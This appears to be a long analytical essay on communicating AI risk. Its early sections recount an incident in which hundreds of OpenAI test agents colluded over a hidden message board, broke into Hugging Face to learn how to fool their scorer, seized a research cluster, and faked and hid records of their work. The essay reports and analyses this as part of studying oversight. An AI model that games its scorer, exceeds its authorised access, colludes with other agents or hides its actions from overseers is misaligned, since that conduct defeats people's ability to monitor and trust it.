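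Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July. The same day, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee saying that the agent wasn't trying to break things.

OpenAI gave more details on 5 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, including the existence of a secret message board. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, wrote that his favourite detail was that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel the login credentials OpenAI's agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

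### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The AI safety organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research published their own 91 pages the same day.

Some of the worst facts came from OpenAI itself. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dated the agents' first message to one another to 12 May and disclosed that an internal team saw such activity later that month. In early July the agents overloaded a shared system and caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the board. The agents soon set up another, and by 19 July they had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters (a group of linked computers). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*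 (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The new dates also cast doubt on the impression OpenAI gave in July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after it happened. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security team did discover the agents' activity internally, as the company had said, but only after Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in.

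The outside investigators established how many agents were involved and what they were trying to do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few agents coordinated the others by assigning them work, and some persuaded agents nearing their time limit to sacrifice their own test results for an experiment that might help the group.

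The agents' motive was also stranger than OpenAI had first suggested. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any of the tests, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so they could have just handed in the answers. OpenAI's July account had some basis, since an AI classifier found signs that 89 of 100 agents wanted solutions or other agents' work, but it found an interest in the scorer in 97.

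METR also found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that they were going beyond what anyone had asked. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents' reasoning contradicts the idea that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Hugging Face had worked largely from traces on its own servers, which show what an intruder did but give little indication of why. OpenAI held the records of the agents' reasoning and let the investigators read them.

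The outside report was more alarming than the July post largely because it answered questions the post had left open. Hundreds of agents that divide up the work, know they have no permission and try to hide what they did are harder to dismiss than a model that cheats in an exam, which sounds like a faulty product. The agents tried many ways of altering the records of their actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contain results that an agent had faked.

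Some of the details were reassuring. The faked results were small trials, and wherever the investigators found an agent explaining why it wanted to alter its records, it was trying to mislead the scorer rather than a person. A few agents did mislead people elsewhere, for instance by giving malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions.

These totals also depend on definitions. METR says that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, but looser criteria had earlier given about 50%. A speaker could quote either figure in good faith, but the two would give listeners very different ideas of how common the behaviour was.

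### How independent is an invited evaluator?

OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood, and it could decline to invite them next time. When an airliner crashes, the airline doesn't choose which days the accident investigators may examine. In this case the company did, under terms that METR lists in its report:

- *Questions:* The two sides agreed on seven. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier article, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the nature of the tests had contributed. The agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were any good.
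- *Dates:* OpenAI set the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first message board in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster.
- *Access:* Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away.
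- *Text:* OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general terms of the agreement. It allowed thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, though the private version of the report had more than a hundred.
- *Money:* METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and cuts, although it stands by its conclusions. It also states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the text says so. Other developers could copy this practice, because it tells readers where the gaps are and whether they matter. The marked cuts were usually made for intellectual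 property reasons, so most of them protect OpenAI's business rather than the public.

The investigators' most useful work may have been checking whether they had seen enough transcripts. By the second visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 that it had selected. They took 15 messages about the attack from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then used a simple search, which the investigators could inspect, to select nearly 1,200 transcripts for them, including some they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

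METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had successfully faked results in their own transcripts. If it had stopped after the two days it was originally given, its report would have been honest but would have missed this. Readers of any outside evaluation should therefore ask who selected the records and how the evaluators tested whether anything was missing.

The three investigators had the records but could not read them all themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no case in which the model lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

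Lay readers should give a fair amount of trust to findings in such a report that embarrass the host, because the host had a reason to object to them and they stayed in. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented 700 rogue agents, for example. The absence of a finding is weaker evidence, because the investigators may not have had permission to look. The contents list of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thinks that one such safeguard would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its agreement, so readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's claim.

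A government body that chooses its own tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos, is in a stronger position, although it also needs the developer to give it access. A law could go further by letting investigators set the questions and dates after a serious incident and allowing the company to request cuts only for safety or security reasons. Such an investigation would take longer. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could last weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was a worthwhile start, but OpenAI should allow further investigations.

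### Telling the story to conservatives and liberals

Speakers could also cite the Hugging Face incident as a real event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes what happened when a script about AI risk included the incident.

Engagious sells message testing to clients and has run its tests online since 2020. In a *dial test*, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The groups also heard a script by an imaginary opponent who was optimistic about technology, and Engagious reports that they found many of the script's promises hard to believe.

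The first script began with present harms and then argued that listeners should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. It reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible scaremongering. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

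| | Round one, late July | Round two, August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Conservatives | Not convinced by the warnings | Grudgingly willing to accept regulation, and keener on specific rules |
| Liberals | Fairly convinced by the warnings | In favour of specific rules, but some doubted that companies would obey them |

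An example may persuade conservatives better than a famous name does, but these tests can't establish that, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Two or three weeks of news had also passed. If the second group was more worried, any of these changes could be the reason, or its members may have been more worried to begin with. A controlled comparison would randomly assign people, on the same day, to two scripts that differ only in whether they mention the executives or the break-in.

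A document about persuading people of AI risks should let them check its evidence, but this one has other gaps. It doesn't give the number of participants or the dial scores, so readers can't tell what "sizable" means. It also doesn't report the effect of the Hugging Face story separately for conservatives and liberals, or say who paid for the tests. The client may well have wanted arguments for regulation, since the main finding is that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", but that is a guess.

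In the first round, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. So the incident may have made the danger more believable without being necessary to win support for the measures.

The last session took place on 20 August, six days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, so the participants reacted to the story without knowing what the outside investigators had found. An account can persuade people before anyone independent has confirmed it, and this one would presumably have persuaded them even if the investigators had later found that OpenAI was wrong. Outside evaluation gives careful listeners a better reason to believe a warning, but we don't know from these tests whether it makes the warning more persuasive.

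### Where none of this helps

A company can't disclose a danger it hasn't noticed. In early July the leaders handling the outage didn't know that agents were using a message board, so no rule about redaction or fingerprints would have revealed it, though better monitoring might have.

Records can also be wrong before anyone secures them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, when agents already had enough control over the system to alter or delete messages. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the copy that day, readers could have confirmed that nobody at the company changed it later, but they still couldn't have known whether agents had tampered with the board before it was copied. METR thinks such tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out. Cotra, one of its investigators, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident might be the last major warning shot people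 get. If she is right that future agents will hide their activity better, outside investigators will need more than the transcripts.

A lethal pathogen's sequence never becomes safe to publish, so a developer's promise to release it after a delay is either reckless or empty. The public will have to rely on totals and on outsiders who have read the material.

No document will satisfy a listener who thinks the developer and its evaluators are working together. The Nation reports that surprisingly many progressive critics dismissed the summer's reports as marketing. The best answer to them is probably Hugging Face's announcement, because the company was the victim, had its own records, and went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

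The hardest case is an event of a kind that has never happened, such as a permanent loss of control. Each of the five options shows people evidence that already exists, and there are no records of such an event to redact, lodge or hand to an evaluator. Outsiders could examine some of the steps towards it. For instance, they could place agents like these in staged situations to see whether they would do something worse, which is close to one of the questions that OpenAI's agreement with METR left out. But even a complete answer would describe how particular models behaved in a test, and it would still take an argument to draw conclusions about a future system.

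Agents did escape from a test and attack a company, but agents causing a catastrophe remained conjecture. Engagious therefore overstates the change when it writes that conjecture in the first round "became reality" in the second. Big Technology more accurately calls the incident a glimpse of what people in the industry fear, and the rest speculation for now.

A speaker can make the same distinction by saying, "About 700 AI agents joined an attack on a company without being told to. Outside investigators read the records, but OpenAI decided which questions they could answer. I think more capable agents could one day do this to a whole country's computers, but nobody can show you evidence of that yet." A listener can check the first two sentences and knows the third is the speaker's own judgement.

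## Choosing who gives the warning

Listeners who can't examine the evidence for a warning have to judge the person who gives it. This is awkward with AI because the people who have seen the most evidence usually work for the company that built the model, used to work there, or need its permission to see more.

### Access and interest

OpenAI could read the reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face because it was running them. Its researchers can read such records because they work there, and many AI researchers own shares in their employer. People with no stake in the company usually don't have access to the records.

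| Speaker | What he can see | What he gains if people believe him | What he risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly everything about its own models | Attention, investors, a say in the rules | Lost sales, strict regulation |
| Current employee | His own team's work | Influence over the company | His job and his shares |
| Former employee | What he remembers from before he left | Attention, perhaps a new career | A lawsuit, old friends |
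| Invited evaluator | What the developer shows him | More demand for evaluations | The next invitation |
| Official | Confidential briefings | Budget and powers | Ridicule if nothing happens |
| Campaigner or academic | Mostly what everyone else sees | Donations or grants | His reputation |

A developer that sounds alarmed may impress investors and frighten regulators, so its stake in the outcome doesn't show whether it is exaggerating the danger or playing it down. Coxon thinks people in the industry often play it down. His resignation thread, which appears in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, describes executives and senior researchers who express fear in private but choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable.

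Outsiders have interests too. Schneier on Security (2023) described public statements about AI as battles between factions, some worried about the far future, some about chatbots and deepfakes, and others motivated by revenue or national security.

### Whom Americans trust

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% said "not so much" and 45% said none at all), while 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of respondents had that concern but little or no trust in the executives who warn about it.

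People can also believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it to manage the risk. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions aloud. One question quoted Elon Musk calling AI a bigger danger than nuclear warheads. According to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many respondents took his warnings seriously, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk.

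YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025, and 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026). That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent such a low one. The other 85% includes people who didn't know, so not all of them distrusted the companies.

The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists in general would act in the public's best interests. The nearest figure for campaigners is for non-governmental organisations. In the 2025 Trust Barometer from Edelman, a public relations firm, 58% of people in 28 countries trusted these organisations to do what is right.

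| Who | Trusted to do what | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac) | Not specified | 24% |
| AI companies (Anthropic) | Make decisions about AI | 15% |
| State and local government (Anthropic) | Make decisions about AI | 19% |
| Federal government (Anthropic) | Make decisions about AI | 20% |
| International bodies (Anthropic) | Make decisions about AI | 20% |
| Independent experts (Anthropic) | Make decisions about AI | 43% |
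| Scientists (Pew) | Act in the public's best interests | 76% |
| Non-governmental organisations (Edelman) | Do what is right | 58% |

Only the five Anthropic rows are directly comparable. People may trust an expert to explain a problem but not to be in charge of dealing with it, which could explain much of the gap between independent experts and scientists. The Edelman figure covers food banks as well as groups that warn about AI, and business scored slightly higher in the same survey, at 62%.

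Other polls also show low trust in officials on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, and CBS News found that most doubt government policy will ensure people use it appropriately. A minister who repeats a developer's private briefing therefore may not make it more believable.

An independent scientist looks like the best choice for most audiences, but not all. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the only people with positive net trust were the respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5). These figures seem to measure who is trusted to use AI, but they are still a reason to give a warning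 that listeners can explain correctly to family and friends.

### The charge that fear sells

*Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, March 2023) charged in its headline that the startups selling AI want you to be afraid of it. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, had described a related habit among critics in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). He called it *criti-hype*, meaning criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' inflated account of its power. His examples included critics of social media who took the companies' word for how well their algorithms could manipulate people.

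Suppose a company claims that its software can read a job applicant's character from their face. A critic who warns that employers will soon know what everyone is really like is repeating the company's sales pitch. Testing the software and finding that it guesses at random would do the company real damage.

Vinsel's idea is a useful warning to campaigners, but it applies only when the makers exaggerate what their technology can do. If the software could read character, the first critic would be right. So someone who dismisses a warning as criti-hype still has to show that the technology can't do what people say it can.

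Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. The cigarette makers responded to unwelcome science by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, he argues, flood the debate with possible future risks. Both tactics can delay regulation. But the cigarette makers cast doubt on evidence that their product killed people, while an AI company that says its own product might kill people gives its opponents something to quote.

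Newport made the best-known version of the charge in June 2026, in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a guest essay for the New York Times. He used *doom trolling* to mean solemnly describing the harm your products will do while acting helpless to prevent it. His examples were an Anthropic report on AI that builds its own successor and Sam Altman's comparison of OpenAI's work to the atomic bomb.

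According to Newport, either the companies believe what they say and must stop work at once and lobby to make their competitors stop, or they don't believe it and are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He suggests they may want to look powerful before selling shares to the public, attract engineers who share these fears, or, as the White House adviser David Sacks alleged, obtain rules that hold back smaller competitors.

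A third possibility is that a company believes in the danger and also believes the danger would be greater if it left the race. Newport replies that someone else's willingness to do wrong doesn't give you the right to do it. He may well be correct, but his argument is about whether the companies are behaving decently, and a company that behaves badly can still be right about the danger.

Newport also asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it. He uses the example to show how strangely AI companies behave, but it also counts against the charge that their warnings are marketing, because nobody would take Ford's announcement for an advertisement. Some AI risks, though, come from abilities that customers pay for. A model that can break into a bank can also help a bank find the holes in its own software, so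 a warning about hacking may well attract buyers. A warning that a model might escape its owner's control seems less likely to do so.

On 14 September 2026, President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, and the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that, the week before, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had called the alarm a "psyop" tied to the elections. In Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*, Trump asks why AI companies want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

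That question is a problem for the claim that the warnings are marketing. Newport thinks the companies warn because it makes them money, while Trump thinks the rules they ask for would ruin them. Both could be partly right if warnings help a company now and rules hurt it later, but anyone who raises both objections needs to explain how they fit together.

Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future has a more consistent view. In Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, she says people can't trust anything these "self-interested billionaires" say but should take the dangers of their technology seriously. She wants lawmakers to listen instead to independent experts and the communities most affected.

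### What warnings cost the companies

People who think the companies are sincere point to what they have given up. OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026 and later shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported. Share prices fell in September as the alarm spread. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that Altman then called a stock market listing in 2026 inadvisable, mainly because of safety concerns. Estimates had put the proceeds at $60 billion or more. Globes acknowledges that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway, and Anthropic carried on preparing its own listing.

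Shelving a product isn't always a sacrifice. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, which is a safety problem but also a defect that would annoy paying customers.

Calls for regulation are the weakest evidence of sincerity, because regulation can favour companies already ahead. If every developer must spend $50 million a year on safety tests, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and half for a startup with $100 million. Whether regulation has this effect depends on how the law is written. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a large company would have little reason to support it as a way to hurt small competitors.

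A slowdown agreed by the whole industry could also benefit the leading company, since nobody would be allowed to catch up. A company that stops alone takes the full loss while its competitors carry on. Listeners should therefore ask whether a company would still accept the loss if its competitors didn't.

### Why a costly act persuades more than words

Economists call an act a *costly signal* if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Such an act is more convincing than a statement, as some invented numbers show.

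Suppose 1,000 companies each have a new model, and a listener thinks each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. He expects 100 dangerous models and 900 harmless ones. Companies risk little by issuing a warning, so suppose 80% of those with dangerous models would do so, as would 60% of those with harmless ones. That gives 80 warnings about dangerous models and 540 about harmless ones. Of the 620 companies that warn, 80 have a dangerous model, so hearing a warning should raise the listener's belief from 10% to about 13%.

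Now suppose a company would pause at its own expense with probability 0.5 if its model were dangerous and 0.1 if it were harmless. Then 50 companies with dangerous models pause, and so do 90 with harmless ones. Since 50 of the 140 companies that pause have a dangerous model, a pause should raise his belief that the model is dangerous to about 36%.

| What the company does | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Listener's belief afterwards |
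|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Pauses at its own expense | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |
| Pauses when its competitors have to pause too | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Doesn't pause | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% |

The pause persuades because companies with harmless models would rarely do it, not just because it is expensive. In the third row, the pause costs the company little compared with its competitors, so many companies with harmless models would also pause, and the listener learns almost nothing from it.

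The last row shows Newport's argument. If pausing is evidence of danger, carrying on must be evidence against danger. Suppose a company warns but doesn't pause, and that the two decisions are independent once we know whether the danger is real. The listener should then put the probability of danger at about 8%, slightly below his starting estimate. His estimate shouldn't fall to zero, because in this example half of the companies with a dangerous model would carry on anyway.

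This depends on the probabilities the listener chooses. Someone who thinks a company would pause as readily for publicity as for a real danger should put 0.5 in both columns, and a pause will then not change his estimate of the risk.

People seem to take a speaker's interests into account without calculating anything. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read arguments about the power of the courts, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal was much more persuasive when he wanted stronger courts than when he wanted weaker ones. This tendency may help explain why the conservatives in the Engagious tests were unmoved by warnings from AI executives, if they assumed the executives were trying to sell something.

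### Former employees

A resignation is a costly act by one person. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) first reported that Jacob Coxon had given up his equity. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that Anthropic's employees receive their shares only after six months, and that Coxon left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain if the company's valuation rose.

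This is good evidence that he meant what he said, and it makes calling his thread a marketing stunt for Anthropic look far-fetched. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. How that would bias him is hard to say, since he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and a frightened public could hurt both. His thread also drew more than 115 million views. Such attention can lead to a book or a job with a campaign, so listeners should count it as a possible gain even if he never wanted it.

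A resignation shows that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. A company with thousands of employees will nearly always have a few who think it reckless, whether or not it is. If ten people from different teams independently left in the same month for the same reason, that would be much stronger evidence. A resignation is also stronger evidence when the person saw the problem himself, and Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

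Dismissed employees are harder to judge than those who resign. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that three researchers warned their firings could have a "chilling" effect on OpenAI's staff. They didn't choose to give up their jobs, so the loss isn't evidence of their sincerity. They may have a grievance, OpenAI has a reason to make them look bad, and outsiders can't check either account against the personnel files.

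Former employees may also have signed away the right to explain themselves. A *confidentiality agreement* forbids them to reveal secrets such as test results, and a *non-disparagement clause* forbids them to criticise the company, even without revealing any secrets. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise.

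Google DeepMind used a similar clause in Britain. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, who had left over the same issue, posted the wording from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Staff who then checked their own contracts found the same clause. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the lifelong part for new employees but has not changed existing contracts.

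British law makes a contract clause void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a *protected disclosure*. The worker must reveal information that he reasonably believes is in the public interest and that tends to show, for example, a crime or a danger to health and safety. A leaked test report might qualify, but a general opinion that superintelligence will probably end badly might not, since it reveals no particular facts. SB 53 protects employees who report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, so someone who posts the same concern on X can't count on its protection.

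A clause can keep staff silent even if no court would uphold it. One DeepMind employee said that if it wasn't enforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Another argued in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* that speaking out is often the only way the public learns about harms. While such clauses are in force, the silence of former staff is poor evidence that a company is safe.

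A former employee who isn't allowed to answer certain questions can say which ones, and publicly ask his old employer to release him from the restriction. The company might have good reasons to keep test results secret, but it would struggle to justify forbidding him from giving his opinion.

### False alarms

Sceptics also judge speakers by earlier warnings. House Speaker Mike Johnson explained Trump's use of the word "hoax" by saying, "we've all seen this movie before." In Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, Trump claims that the people who warn about AI also said climate change would end the world.

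It is reasonable to judge people by their record, as long as the record is their own. Coxon and Hubinger didn't make the climate predictions that critics cite as false alarms, and the planet has warmed roughly as much as the main climate models predicted. The warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos, which critics also cite, are more relevant because AI companies gave them, though it is disputed whether either was false.

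Nobody has measured how a false alarm about AI affects people's response to the next warning. Tornado warnings are the best substitute, because the American weather service issues many of them and about three in four are false alarms. Researchers disagree about how much harm these false alarms do.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, even after accounting for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

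In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor and colleagues also found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, yet residents' impressions of how often warnings were false didn't match the true rate. Residents also disagreed about what a false alarm was. For example, neighbours might disagree about whether a warning was false if the tornado flattened a barn five miles away.

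*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which covers four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States, found no sign that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. A county's true rate of false alarms didn't predict whether people said they would take shelter, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would.

The first study counted deaths and the last relied on what people said about themselves, so the first is better evidence of what people do in a storm. But it couldn't show individual decisions, and places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways the researchers missed. False alarms probably do some damage, but people don't seem to stop listening altogether.

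Including a probability in a warning may limit the damage from false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a program that sometimes raised false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but when the forecast included the probability of frost, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Someone who hears "30% chance of ice" and wakes to dry roads has less reason to feel cheated than someone who heard "ice tonight".

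A resident of Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year and learn from each one, but warnings about AI are rare, come from different people and concern different events. The public may therefore lump them together, as Trump does, and let one company's exaggeration count against a scientist who had nothing to do with it.

### When a warning prevents the harm

The year 2000 computer bug is the standard example of a warning that may have prevented the harm that would have proved it right. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so 1999 was "99" and 2000 would be "00". A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from the year would get 34 on 31 December 1999 and minus 65 the next day. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little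 happened on 1 January 2000.

One explanation is that the repairs worked, and the other is that there was never much to repair. People who had paid for the work preferred the first explanation, while many others concluded that consultants had cheated them.

The sceptics' best evidence is that countries that prepared much less also had few problems. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin concluded that most of the spending was unproductive or misdirected, and that waiting for things to break and then fixing them would often have been cheaper. Defenders can reply that those countries relied less on computers, and that many used foreign software that somebody else had already repaired.

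Programs that nobody had repaired properly are better evidence than either argument. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The fault went unnoticed until May. Both sides were probably partly right, because the danger was real in at least some systems, but one hospital's error can't show that there would have been a worldwide breakdown.

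Warnings about AI will raise the same problem. Developers are now repairing flaws that Mythos found. If no wave of attacks follows, Anthropic can say the repairs prevented it, and Marcus can say there was nothing to prevent. To find out who is right, someone would have to compare the repaired software with similar software that developers didn't repair. If criminals with equally capable models don't attack the unrepaired software either, the warning was exaggerated.

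### Keeping credibility when nothing happens

A speaker can forecast what will happen both with and without precautions. Y2K engineers could have said, "If we leave this hospital's system alone, there's a 90% chance that it gets patients' ages wrong in January. If we repair it, there's a 5% chance." They could also have set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and let a journalist watch it fail. AI developers can similarly test a model with and without its safeguards in a closed environment and publish both results before release. If the model then causes no trouble, people can see from those results what the safeguards prevented.

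If the predicted date passes without the harm occurring, the speaker should be the first to bring it up. He might say, "Two years ago I said there was a 60% chance that an AI system would escape and keep running for a month. It hasn't happened. Companies did improve their monitoring, which I think explains part of it, but I also expected models to be better at hiding than they are. I now think the chance over the next two years is 35%." This is embarrassing, and his critics will quote the first half. But if he never admits a miss, his listeners can't tell whether the harm was prevented or the prediction was wrong, and they will probably assume it was wrong.

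Someone who warned of a harm that didn't happen should claim that the warning helped prevent it only if they can name what people did differently and roughly when. For example, a campaigner who warned of a wave of deepfakes before an election can point to a platform that removed 4,000 of them in the final week. If nobody changed anything and the wave still didn't come, the campaigner was either wrong or lucky.

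## Measuring whether a warning changed minds

A campaigner who says a warning worked should be able to show that it changed somebody's mind. Researchers have three main ways to check this. They can question the same people before and after the warning, randomly choose who hears it, or ask a new national sample the same question every few months.

A before-and-after survey of an audience can't separate the effect of a warning from other causes, because it has no *control group* of similar people who didn't hear the warning. Suppose organisers randomly assign half the people to a talk on AI risk and the other half, the control group, to a talk on gardening. The share who call AI a serious danger rises from 40% to 50% in the first group and from 40% to 46% in the second, because the questionnaire made people think about AI. The warning therefore added only about four of the ten points. National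 polls show whether opinion has changed across a whole country, which matters more to a legislator than a change in any audience, but so much happens between two polls that it is hard to say what caused the change.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

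The audience was asked twice how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range.

Most people didn't change their answer: 61% chose the same range twice, while 29 people went up and 6 went down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which is a better summary of the change than the 20-point figure, because that figure suggests a typical listener's estimate rose by 20 points.

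The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their starting figure was ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. We can therefore infer little from the result about people who would not have come. They might be harder to persuade, or they might be easier because more of them would be hearing the argument for the first time.

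Without a control group, we also can't tell how much of the rise was due to persuasion. People who have just spent an hour with an author may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this. They also report that the data fit an upward shift 3,734 times better than an even split between rises and falls, but this only rules out luck, because a rise caused by politeness would produce the same figure.

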